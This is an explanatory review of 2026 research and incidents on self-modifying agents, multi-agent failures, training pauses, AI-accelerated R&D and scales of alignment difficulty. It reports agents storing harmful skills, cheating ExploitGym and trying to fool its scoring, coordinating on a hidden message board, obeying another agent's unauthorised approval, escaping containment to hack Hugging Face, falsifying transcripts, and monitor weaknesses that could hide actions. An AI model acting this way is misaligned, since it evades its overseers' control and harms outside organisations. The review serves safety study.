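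The results on tools are harder to interpret. In each of 25 pairs of tasks, agents could write a tool for a harmless task and reuse it in a second task where security mattered, such as unpacking a file that might overwrite the system's passwords. On average, eight models behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. But Shao and colleagues do not compare this with agents that wrote a new tool each time, whose tools might have been just as insecure. They also offered six models popular software projects into which they had inserted malicious code. The most cautious model refused to turn the project into a tool only 7.3% of the time. The models were poor at detecting malicious code, which matters more for an agent that keeps what it installs.

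### Learning from harmless experience

An agent that learns from bad examples can be expected to behave badly. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested whether harmless experience does damage too. Agents using seven different models completed ordinary tasks on websites or in a simulated home, and stored lessons from them in memory. The researchers then gave them harmful requests and measured the attack success rate, the share that the agents carried out. The weights never changed. These are the results for four of the models when the memory came from a fixed set of tasks:

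| Model | Harmful browser tasks | Broader web safety test | Dangerous household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% → 23% | 34.6% → 37.7% | 30.1% → 39.0% |
| GPT-4o | 37% → 50% | 56.9% → 63.6% | 21.2% → 29.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% → 61% | 39.7% → 42.5% | 24.5% → 36.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% → 77% | 56.6% → 58.4% | 15.6% → 21.2% |

The rate rose in all 21 combinations of model and test, by 1.8 to 14 points. This consistency is more convincing than any single increase, because some of the increases are small. Claude's increase on the harmful browser tasks, for instance, amounts to only six tasks out of 100.

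Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to the content of the lessons. Lessons from successful tasks describe how to get things done, such as "open the cupboard, then place the object inside", but not when to stop. Retrieving more lessons at once made agents less safe, even though each lesson was harmless. To test whether longer prompts caused the decline, the researchers replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's attack success rate on the browser tasks was 37% without lessons, 51% with lessons it had collected as it went along, and 38% with the extra instructions.

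They also examined cases in which an agent had been safe without the lessons and unsafe with them. Most fitted their explanation, but in 18% to 39% of the cases from the household tests, depending on the model, the agent became unsafe because the lessons fixed its earlier failure to write its plan in the required format. In those cases the agent may have become more able to follow harmful instructions without becoming more willing to do so.

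In the longest experiment, an agent using Qwen3-32B learned from more than 800 tasks. Its attack success rate on the broader web test rose from about 52% to just over 55% and never returned to its starting level. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a continuing decline in safety. The increase is small, about 20 of the 657 test cases, and comes from a single run of one model. In their shorter runs, the rate rose quickly and then levelled off, so the evidence suggests that the loss of safety lasts, but not that it keeps accelerating.

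### Which failures self-modification causes

A before-and-after comparison can mislead because agents behave differently from run to run. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) gave each self-evolving agent a twin that could not change itself. Both worked as the personal assistant of a fictional user with 89 files of emails, calendars, health records and finances. In each of 48 sequences, the agent had five tasks it could learn from. The researchers then froze it and gave both agents five safety tests. An agent might learn, for example, to combine all the user's records to prepare for a medical appointment, and later include health details in a reply to an employer. A language model also judged whether each failure could be traced to a change the agent had saved.

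In the final set of tests, the self-evolving agents failed 316 of 720 and their twins failed none. The zero is less impressive than it looks. An automatic search had rewritten the tests up to five times each, looking for versions that the self-evolving agent would fail and its twin would pass. Das and colleagues say that the resulting runs are not necessarily representative. Their count of every version the search tried is more informative:

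| | Twin failed | Twin stayed safe |
|---|---|---|
| Self-evolving agent failed | 591 | 514 |
| Self-evolving agent stayed safe | 242 | 2,088 |

Both agents failed in 591 cases, so self-modification was not needed for those failures. The self-evolving agent alone failed in 514 cases, and the twin alone failed in 242. If chance explains most of the 242, it probably explains a similar number of the 514. Self-modification would then account for roughly the difference, 272 failures in 3,435 attempts, or 7.9 percentage points. Even that may be too high, since the search was designed to find failures of the self-evolving agent. The attempts also include many rewordings of the same task, so they are weaker evidence than 3,435 separate tests would be.

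The self-evolving agents also completed more of the 720 final tasks, 47.2% compared with 35.7%. They failed most often after changing their tools and skills (55.8% of tests), and less often after changing their instructions (38.8%) or memory (37.1%). One agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only if asked, so it exposed them by default in later tasks.

### Harmful lessons that outlast the task

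Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, isolated the effect of saved skills more directly. Between tasks, they erased everything except the agent's library of skills (reusable written procedures). In one example, a user asks a coding agent to install a script that sends secret settings to an outside address, and to save it as the team's standard. Much later, someone asks only for the standard scripts, and the agent installs the same script again.

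One experiment covered 21 combinations of four agents and six methods of learning skills, all using the MiniMax-M2.7 model. Each agent went through nine malicious tasks and nine harmless ones, then three new harmless tasks, carrying over only its library of saved skills. All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new tasks, and 15 did harm. On average, 13.1% of the new tasks ended in harm, compared with almost none for agents without a library.

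When harmless tasks replaced the malicious ones, the rate fell to 1.5%. This is compatible with the finding of Zhao and colleagues that harmless experience makes agents less safe, because they gave agents harmful requests after that experience, while Mao and colleagues gave them harmless requests. An agent can become more willing to carry out harmful requests without causing harm on its own. The 1.5% is uncertain, because a follow-up on two of the combinations found harm in 16.0% of new tasks before any malicious exposure. In that follow-up, the rate rose to 35.3% after three malicious tasks and 41.3% after nine, so most of the increase came in the first three.

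### Why detected failures persist

An agent that saves a fault could remove it once a test reveals it. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines why this often doesn't happen. In the experiments, language models repeatedly edited small programs that check whether an action is authorised, usually to make them more efficient. One program originally checked permission before every action. A more efficient version saved the answer and checked again only if the user's access token changed, and it passed every test. Then the service began to let people delegate their permissions. Withdrawing a delegated permission didn't change the token, so the more efficient version went on acting without authority.

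The researchers ran 48 such histories with archives and selection rules taken from the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system, OpenEvolve. They changed the permission rules after eight rounds. When the system kept ranking programs by their old scores, it still chose an unsafe program at round 100 in 22 of the histories, although each of those archives contained a correct one. Rescoring the archive with up-to-date tests led it to choose a correct program in all 48. The tests still missed some faults, and on new combinations of events, 3 of the 48 histories were unsafe after 60 rounds with rescoring, compared with 25 without it.

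A second cause is a gate that keeps the current program whenever it rejects every replacement. The current program may have failed the same tests, so keeping it isn't necessarily cautious. Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave two strong models 42 failed programs to repair. In 14 cases, every proposed repair failed too. Keeping the current program left an unsafe one running in all 14 cases, but returning to the original program restored safety in all of them.

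Recovery also depends on which program the model edits. Three weaker models tried to repair the 42 failures over six rounds. When they edited the failed programs, 14 remained unsafe, compared with only one when they started again from the originals. Editing a failed program may preserve the mistaken assumption behind it. The advantage of restarting varied between models, and one model repaired all its programs either way.

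These results suggest that recovery is manageable in an unusually easy setting, where every history started with a correct program and the researchers could specify exactly which actions were permitted. An assistant that handles someone's correspondence has no original version known to be correct, and nobody can list every disclosure that would be inappropriate.

### Remedies and their costs

Researchers have tested several ways to prevent or repair misevolution. Few restore the original level of safety, and some make the agent less useful:

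| Remedy | Tested by | Improvement | Cost or remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent to treat memories as references, not rules | Shao and colleagues | Harmful coding requests carried out fell from 20.6% to 13.1% | The rate was 0.6% before the agent had a memory |
| Tell the agent to check outside software before adopting it | Shao and colleagues | Qwen3-235B's refusal of malicious projects rose from 7.3% to 69.0% | It still adopted nearly a third |
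| Retrain the model on safety after it has trained itself | Shao and colleagues | Safe answers rose from 59.5% to 62.75% | Extra computing, without a full recovery |
| Store examples of refusals in memory | Zhao and colleagues | Much smaller rise in harmful actions | The agent completed fewer harmless tasks |
| Remove unsafe steps from skills and retire harmful skills | Mao and colleagues | Harm in new tasks fell from 21.3% to 4.0% | Completion of those tasks fell from 53.3% to 40.7% |
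| The same, with checks that skills remain useful | Mao and colleagues | Harm fell from 21.3% to 5.3% | Completion fell to 52.0% |
| Monitor the agent's written reasoning | Das and colleagues | Caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs | Flagged 11 of 113 safe outputs |
| Retest before use, and return to a version that passes | Zhang, Wang and colleagues | All programs in the main study ended fully correct, and running costs fell by over 43% on average | The saving leaves out the cost of testing |

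Mao and colleagues' method looks less special beside the alternatives they tested. SecureClaw, an existing security add-on that applies fixed rules, cut harm to 4.7% and raised completion to 60.0%. A version of their system that considered only usefulness, with no safety signals, cut harm to 8.0% and raised completion to 72.0%. Each figure comes from 150 tasks, so the gap between their method's 4.0% harm and SecureClaw's 4.7% is one task. Keeping the skill library tidy may by itself provide much of the benefit. Their method did stand out at keeping unsafe skills from being retrieved, which could matter more over a longer period.

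The reasoning monitor would raise many false alarms in ordinary use. About 41% of the outputs in its test were harmful. If only 1% were, the monitor would catch 71 of the 100 harmful outputs in every 10,000 but also flag about 960 safe ones, so roughly 93% of its alarms would be false. It also caught only 54.8% of the harmful outputs from agents that had changed their tools, compared with about 90% for those that had changed their instructions or memory. An agent's reasoning can be harmless even when it goes on to call a faulty tool.

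### Size of effect, length of run and strength of model

The experiments use different tests, so their percentages are only roughly comparable:

| Experiment | What the agent learned from | Increase in unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, coding agent with memory | Three rounds of software tasks | 20 points |
| Zhao and colleagues, fixed memory | 812 web tasks or 269 household tasks | 1.8 to 14 points |
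| Zhao and colleagues, longest run | More than 800 web tasks | About 3 points |
| Mao and colleagues, saved skills | 18 tasks, half of them malicious | About 13 points |
| Das and colleagues, all versions of the tests | Up to five tasks | About 8 points |

Longer runs did not produce larger effects. The kind of experience an agent stores seems to matter more, since a few malicious tasks or one unfortunate refund did more damage than hundreds of ordinary web tasks. Agents whose weights were retrained may be an exception, because their safety fell gradually as training went on. This reading is tentative because no experiment varied both the length of the run and the kind of experience.

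Stronger models did not reliably degrade less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started with the lowest attack success rate on harmful browser tasks, and its rate rose by the fewest percentage points, but its proportional increase was about the same as GPT-4o's. In the household tests, only DeepSeek-V3.2 worsened by more points than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Among the models that Shao and colleagues gave misleading histories, GPT-5 was the safest and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a leading model at the time, was the least safe. Das and colleagues found failure rates of 30.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 40.8% for Grok 4.3 and 60.8% for Kimi K2.5, but their search tailored the tests to each model, so the rates are not directly comparable.

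Greater ability may even increase some risks. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues changed the permission rules in another set of histories, 22 of the 24 programs optimised by GPT-5.6 Sol became unsafe, while all those optimised by Qwen3 Coder, a weaker model, remained correct. A better programmer may find more shortcuts, each relying on an assumption that can later turn out to be false. GPT-5.6 Sol also repaired its programs quickly once the system gave it the new test results and stopped relying on old scores.

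### What small experiments leave open about frontier training

Companies that train the most advanced models change weights on a far larger scale than any of these experiments did. Only Shao and colleagues measured how changes to the weights affect safety. They studied models with 7 to 70 billion weights, and the self-training they examined was meant to improve ability, not safety. A company can mix safety examples into every stage of training and test each version before release, so its models may lose much less safety per round.

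A test that compares each version with the one before might also miss a small loss. If each new version carried out 0.1 percentage points more of the harmful requests it received, a test with 100 requests would almost never reveal the difference between two successive versions, but after 200 versions the rate would have risen by 20 points. Comparing each version with the original would expose this drift, but only in behaviour that the test covers.

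Most of the agents in these experiments are also easy to reset. If an agent's weights are frozen, deleting its saved notes, skills and tools restores the original agent. A model trained on data that an earlier model wrote is harder to repair, because nobody can pick out the inherited fault from its weights. None of the agents designed and trained the next generation of its own underlying model, so the experiments cannot show how faults would pass between generations. The experiments also did not test whether an agent would resist correction to preserve its goals, as some theories predict.

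Even for small agents, Chen, Feng and colleagues found little evidence on whether repairs last once an agent starts changing itself again. By the time someone deletes an unsafe skill, the agent may have copied the same step into a tool, a note or another agent's instructions. Whoever makes the repair has to find every copy, because an attacker can exploit any one that still works.

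## What has been observed in large multi-agent systems in use

Most experiments on self-modifying agents follow one agent at a time. Most of the evidence on how hundreds or thousands of automated systems affect one another comes from accidents. One of the most closely studied accidents happened long before language models could use tools.

### The Flash Crash

On May 6, 2010, US share and futures prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour, an event known as the Flash Crash. Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), spent nearly five months reconstructing it. The crash centred on the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Traders were already nervous about economic news from Europe, and buyers were becoming scarce. A firm then used a computer program to sell 75,000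 contracts worth more than $4 billion. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) said that there was "no one culprit" and that the disruption spread to other markets within minutes.

The program sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, as WatersTechnology reported in *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. High volume usually means there are plenty of buyers, but that afternoon high-speed trading firms' programs were buying contracts and quickly reselling them to one another. The regulators' staff found that in one 14-second period these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

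If trading rises from 40,000 contracts a minute to 80,000 because firms pass the same contracts back and forth, the selling program, which sells 9% of the volume, doubles its sales from 3,600 a minute to 7,200, even though no new buyer has appeared. The E-mini fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. This could happen without a programming error, because each program could follow its own rule correctly while their combined trading drove prices down.

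At 2:45 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, according to FIA's *Special report: CFTC and SEC hold first meeting of joint advisory committee*. SEC staff (2010) dated the start of the recovery to this pause. The large selling program kept selling for several more minutes as prices rose. The pause therefore worked without anyone having to identify or remove the original cause.

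The five-second pause applied only to futures, and it did not restore order in shares, which many firms had also stopped trading. Some shares briefly sold for a penny and others for $100,000, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that an advisory committee to the regulators thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after a major news event. Stock exchanges can cancel a trade after it has happened, an advantage that operators of AI agents usually lack.

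### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. After the attack, OpenAI invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

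Most of the agents on the board were stuck on their tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks agents discussed there were among the 198 of 898 ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Many agents had already obtained the expected answer by cheating. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to reject an answer obtained that way, so they looked for ways to fool it. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not make the check they expected, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

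The agents had been using message boards for two months before the attack. OpenAI's technical report gives most of this timeline:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | One agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file | No known response |
| Late May | Agents exchanged more notes and reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this activity |
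| June 27 | Agents' activity set off a security alert | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, but advised that the run did not need to stop |
| July 4–7 | Heavy activity knocked out an internal service | OpenAI made repairs, which also erased the board, and resumed testing |
| July 8 | Agents set up a new board | OpenAI did not detect it |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16, without knowing who was behind it |
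| July 19–20 | Agents took control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and link them to the intrusion |

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before OpenAI did. OpenAI's alert came 11 days after the new board appeared and eight days after the break-in began, and staff didn't immediately connect the alert to the break-in. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, they found out when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them while dealing with its own intrusion.

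### Unforeseen behaviour or poor containment

On one reading of the incident, interacting agents produced behaviour nobody had foreseen. Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached milestones its members could not have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. One agent became a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it.

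Agents also changed one another's behaviour. In one case OpenAI described, an agent reasoned that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but did so after another agent posted an approval without the authority to give it. Other agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. Testing any one of these agents alone would not have revealed the effect of the messages. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication came from deliberately training agents to work together, and that the agents then used this skill in situations where nobody wanted it.

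Some of this was already known. Staff had seen the message board in May and June, and researchers have known for years that AI systems cheat on tests. But they did not anticipate how far these behaviours would go in combination.

The other reading is that OpenAI contained the agents badly and that better engineering would have prevented the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the missed warnings. To measure the models' full hacking ability, OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that it uses in its public products. In a later test, restoring ChatGPT's standard instructions and software made the model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. The monitors that read agents' reasoning were not running during the original tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than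 a day before the breach.

These estimates probably overstate how well the safeguards work. OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so they were designed to detect behaviour it already knew about. A warning also helps only if people act on it, and on June 27 they let the run continue. Even a hundredfold improvement may not be enough when so many agents are running. A proportional reduction in attackers would have left seven of the 700, and a single agent was enough to start the message board.

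Events since July give each reading some support. In September another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, even though the company had tightened its security. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training. It reported no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

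METR and Redwood separately reported in October that an earlier review had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

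The evidence from this incident favours the second reading. The Flash Crash unfolded in minutes, but OpenAI had weeks of warnings and several days between the new board and the break-in. In Perrow's terms, the agents had high interactive complexity but not especially tight coupling, so people had time to step in. Better containment would limit the harm such a group can do but would not make its behaviour much easier to predict.

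### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI could still stop its systems after the incident, though not all at once. It halted the ExploitGym tests on July 20. By July 23 its staff reported that they had shut down all work using the family of models behind most of the attack, but they found and shut down one more version on July 29. Stopping the agents also did not remove what they had left behind. On July 19, agents using a different model had found material from the earlier attack and used it to regain administrator access to an internal service.

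Both companies then paused training, sometimes for reasons that went beyond a single incident:

| Company and start | What it paused or delayed | Stated reason | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face incident and the abilities of its next model | Two weeks |
| Anthropic, summer | Some higher-risk reinforcement learning | Unauthorised actions by Claude during tests | Several weeks |
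| OpenAI, September 20 | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model's unauthorised internet access | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | The main training run for its next model | More time to improve safety and security | At least six weeks |

*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) covers the first Anthropic pause, which the company announced on August 31. The Tribune reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* that OpenAI resumed training on October 1 with internet access blocked. OpenAI had also shelved the public release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour.

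Anthropic announced the November delay at the end of that month. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses any new frontier model to help build later ones. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) notes that Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. A fault that develops slowly could easily go unnoticed in 14 days. At OpenAI, 60 days passed between the first note and the break-in at Hugging Face.

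The pauses are good evidence that developers could stop and restart training on computers they control. They are weaker evidence that developers could stop copies of a model that customers already rely on, or copies whose weights someone has stolen. Anthropic disclosed in its filing to sell shares to the public that it had delayed training a new model by more than a month, partly to guard against such theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

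Stopping a system also depends on someone recognising the need to stop it. The exchange's five-second pause started automatically, whereas OpenAI's staff had to interpret an alert and decide what to do. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It eventually wants the most severe cases to trigger an automatic shutdown.

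### How much of AI development AI now does

The 14-day wait matters because AI systems already do much of the work of building their successors. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its software in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude had led.

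These shares do not measure how much faster Anthropic develops AI. An AI system can write most of the code while people make the most important decisions. Anthropic acknowledges that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue, and says that counting lines of code overstates productivity.

Human review appears to be under pressure. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If engineers spent the same amount of time on review, each line would get one-eighth as much attention. Anthropic has added a Claude reviewer that checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws. A test on old code found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. This check helps, but the same family of models now writes most of the changes and helps to approve them,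 so the reviewer may miss the same problems as the writer.

Anthropic had earlier reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on an 11-week investigation with access to internal data and unreleased models. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

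METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the current acceleration, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On that estimate, AI's help raised the pace from about 1.2 times the old one to about 1.9 times. But METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training entirely by itself, as CNA reported in *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

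The 1.9 figure is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion.

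| Figure | Who produced it |
|---|---|
| Claude wrote over 80% of merged code in May 2026 | Anthropic, from its own records |
| Claude led 26% of research and development in August 2026 | Anthropic, with its own models as raters |
| Researchers produced about 4 times as much with AI in March 2026 | The median guess of 130 Anthropic employees about their own work |
| Employees were about 12 times as productive with the best internal model | Anthropic employees, in informal polls and interviews that METR used |
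| Models improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 | METR, using Anthropic's version of a public capability index |

All but the last figure are self-reported, and the last relies on company data. The twelvefold figure, from The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, looks hard to reconcile with a pace that has less than doubled. Employees may be overestimating the benefit, or both figures could be roughly right if AI speeds up only part of the work. For example, if AI makes half the work 12 times faster and leaves the other half, such as waiting for training runs, unchanged, the whole job takes 0.5 + 0.5/12 ≈ 0.54 of the original time. That is about 1.85 times as fast.

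A single estimate of faster progress is not enough to distinguish a one-time jump from the start of a feedback loop that keeps accelerating. If progress stays at 1.9 times its old rate, two years will bring 3.8 years' worth of progress at the old rate. If better models raise the rate by another factor of 1.9 in the second year, the total will be about 5.5 years' worth. METR found no convincing evidence of bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of them.

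The result also surprised people who follow the field closely. Zvi reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Forecasting is even harder for people outside these companies, because the strongest evidence of acceleration comes from models Anthropic has not released.

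### What incident reports can show

Incident reports can establish that something is possible. The events of July 2026, for example, showed that agents assigned to separate tasks can organise an attack together. Reports can also show how long people took to notice, which safeguards were off and whether a shutdown worked. They are much less useful for estimating how often such incidents happen, because companies seldom publish anything about runs in which nothing went wrong.

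In one of the few cases where a total was given, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. If one run caused each breach, the rate was about 1 in 47,000. But most of those runs may have had no way to reach an outside system, so the rate among runs with internet access could be far higher. The rate is also a poor guide to ordinary use, where agents have different tasks and more safeguards.

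The 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face read the same messages and influenced one another, so their failures were not independent. In an estimate of how often large groups of agents get out of control, they are closer to a single case.

The published cases leave out an unknown number of failures as well as uneventful runs, so nobody can tell whether they overstate or understate how often these systems fail. OpenAI learned of its agents' role only after the victim had published its own discovery. After a wider review, it has since informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Google disclosed in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked, that Gemini had hacked three companies in May.

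Limited access also restricts what investigators can find. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 full transcripts, but there was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small passages that the agents had successfully falsified. OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry, which left out most of the earlier warnings and the company's own response, and it could redact non-public information. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* on the forum LessWrong called for the kind of access and editorial independence that US transport accident investigators have.

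METR has asked for deeper investigations that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and test whether the planned remedies work, as The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Even thorough investigators can miss a cause. Five years after the Flash Crash, US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to it by placing large orders he intended to cancel. Regulators had not mentioned him in their report.

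## Proposed scales and thresholds of difficulty

Agents hacked several outside companies in 2026. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, call the year's incidents the first real cases of "bounded loss of control". Someone else could call the same incidents bad engineering that better engineering would fix. The two descriptions don't conflict, because one is about how much control people lost and the other about how hard it is to keep. Proposed scales measure four different things:

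- how hard it is to keep AI systems under control
- how much control people have lost in a particular case
- how far a system can improve itself or its successors
- how often people are willing to let a system fail

### How hard the problem is

In 2023 Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, compared the difficulty of making advanced AI safe with that of older problems. His scale runs from "trivial" to "impossible", with the steam engine, the Apollo Moon programme and P versus NP in between, in that order. P versus NP is the unsolved mathematical question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check.

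*How hard a problem is alignment* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts rough numbers on these labels. Most of them are estimates that the essay's author obtained from chatbots:

| Problem | Person-years of work |
|---|---|
| Steam engine safety, 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | About 3.5 million |
| P versus NP | 3,000–6,000 so far, perhaps 6,000–60,000 in all |
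| AI safety since 2001 | 3,600–27,000 so far |

By these estimates, solving P versus NP may take no more labour than making steam engines safe did. It ranks as harder than Apollo because nobody knows which new idea would solve it, so hiring more people may not help. On this reading of Olah's scale, ordinary engineering stops being enough somewhere between Apollo and P versus NP.

The essay puts AI safety at 10–20% done, which is a guess, and places its difficulty between that of the steam engine and Apollo. If people have done 10,000 person-years of work so far, the total would be 50,000 to 100,000. That total depends as much on the guess about progress as on the count of person-years, and there is no good way to check the guess. People had put about 27,000 person-years into rocketry by 1954, 15 years before the Moon landing, but according to the essay most informed observers would still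 have said a landing was decades or generations away.

Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, thinks the difficulty depends on whether people can check a system's work. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he writes that training away easily detectable faults is a trivial or steam-engine problem. Once a system does work that people can't evaluate, its developers no longer know which behaviour to reward, and he thinks the problem could be as hard as the Apollo programme. He is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP.

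He worries most about training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business, because these reward a system for gathering money and influence. In early 2024 he gave this a 20–25% chance of becoming a catastrophic problem, and in late 2025 he thought developers had done too little of this training to show whether it would. Over the same period he lowered, from 5–10% to 1–5%, his estimate of the chance that learning to predict text would by itself produce a misaligned model.

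*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* objects that people would probably fail even at that level of difficulty unless governments and developers took the risk of extinction more seriously. The history of steam supports this objection, since engineers had 200 years to learn and boilers killed people in the meantime. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky similarly expects people to need a solution that works on "the first critical try". A moderately difficult problem can therefore be very dangerous if there is little time and no second attempt.

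Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios for how difficult AI safety could be. In the optimistic scenario, existing training methods are largely sufficient. These include reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, and Constitutional AI, in which an AI judges the answers against written principles. In the intermediate scenario, these methods are not enough, but a substantial scientific effort can prevent a catastrophe. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

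Anthropic planned to respond to the pessimistic scenario by collecting evidence that safety methods fail and warning the world. It also wrote that this scenario might look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, which would leave little time for a warning. Olah suggested that tests on weaker models could partly address this by revealing the problem early, since models may try to deceive people before they are good at it.

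The most detailed scale is by Sammy Martin. In *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, Martin (2023) ranks the problem by which method would be enough to make a very powerful AI safe:

| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Avoiding clearly bad goals in training |
| 2 | Human feedback |
| 3 | Human feedback plus AI feedback, as in Constitutional AI |
| 4 | Scalable oversight |
| 5 | Scalable oversight that AI researchers help to improve |
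| 6 | Oversight that also examines a model's internal workings |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous systems that people can still contain |
| 8 | A theory of how AI systems generalise, worked out in advance |
| 9 | A different kind of AI, replacing deep learning |
| 10 | Nothing, because the problem has no solution |

Martin thinks ordinary methods stop working after level 3. Beyond that level, he assumes that a capable system with perfect ratings from people has probably learned to tell them what they want to hear, so good behaviour is weak evidence of good aims. After level 7, he assumes a "sharp left turn", a sudden gain in ability that makes all earlier methods obsolete, and that experiments would then come too late or be too dangerous to run. In 2023, he placed practice at the time between levels 2 and 3.

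The levels are hard to use because a method that isn't good enough can still make a system look safe for a while. A developer using level 3 methods might see the same good results whether the true difficulty is level 3 or level 7. The follow-up *How difficult is AI Alignment?* adds that checking whether a system is aligned gets harder at higher levels.

Pistillo and colleagues recently reported that standard tests failed to distinguish released models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, including one called "Hacker-Opus". This weakens Hubinger's 2025 observation that the misaligned models found so far had been easy to detect. The result doesn't show that ordinary training produces such models, so it is evidence about the tests more than about how hard the whole problem is.

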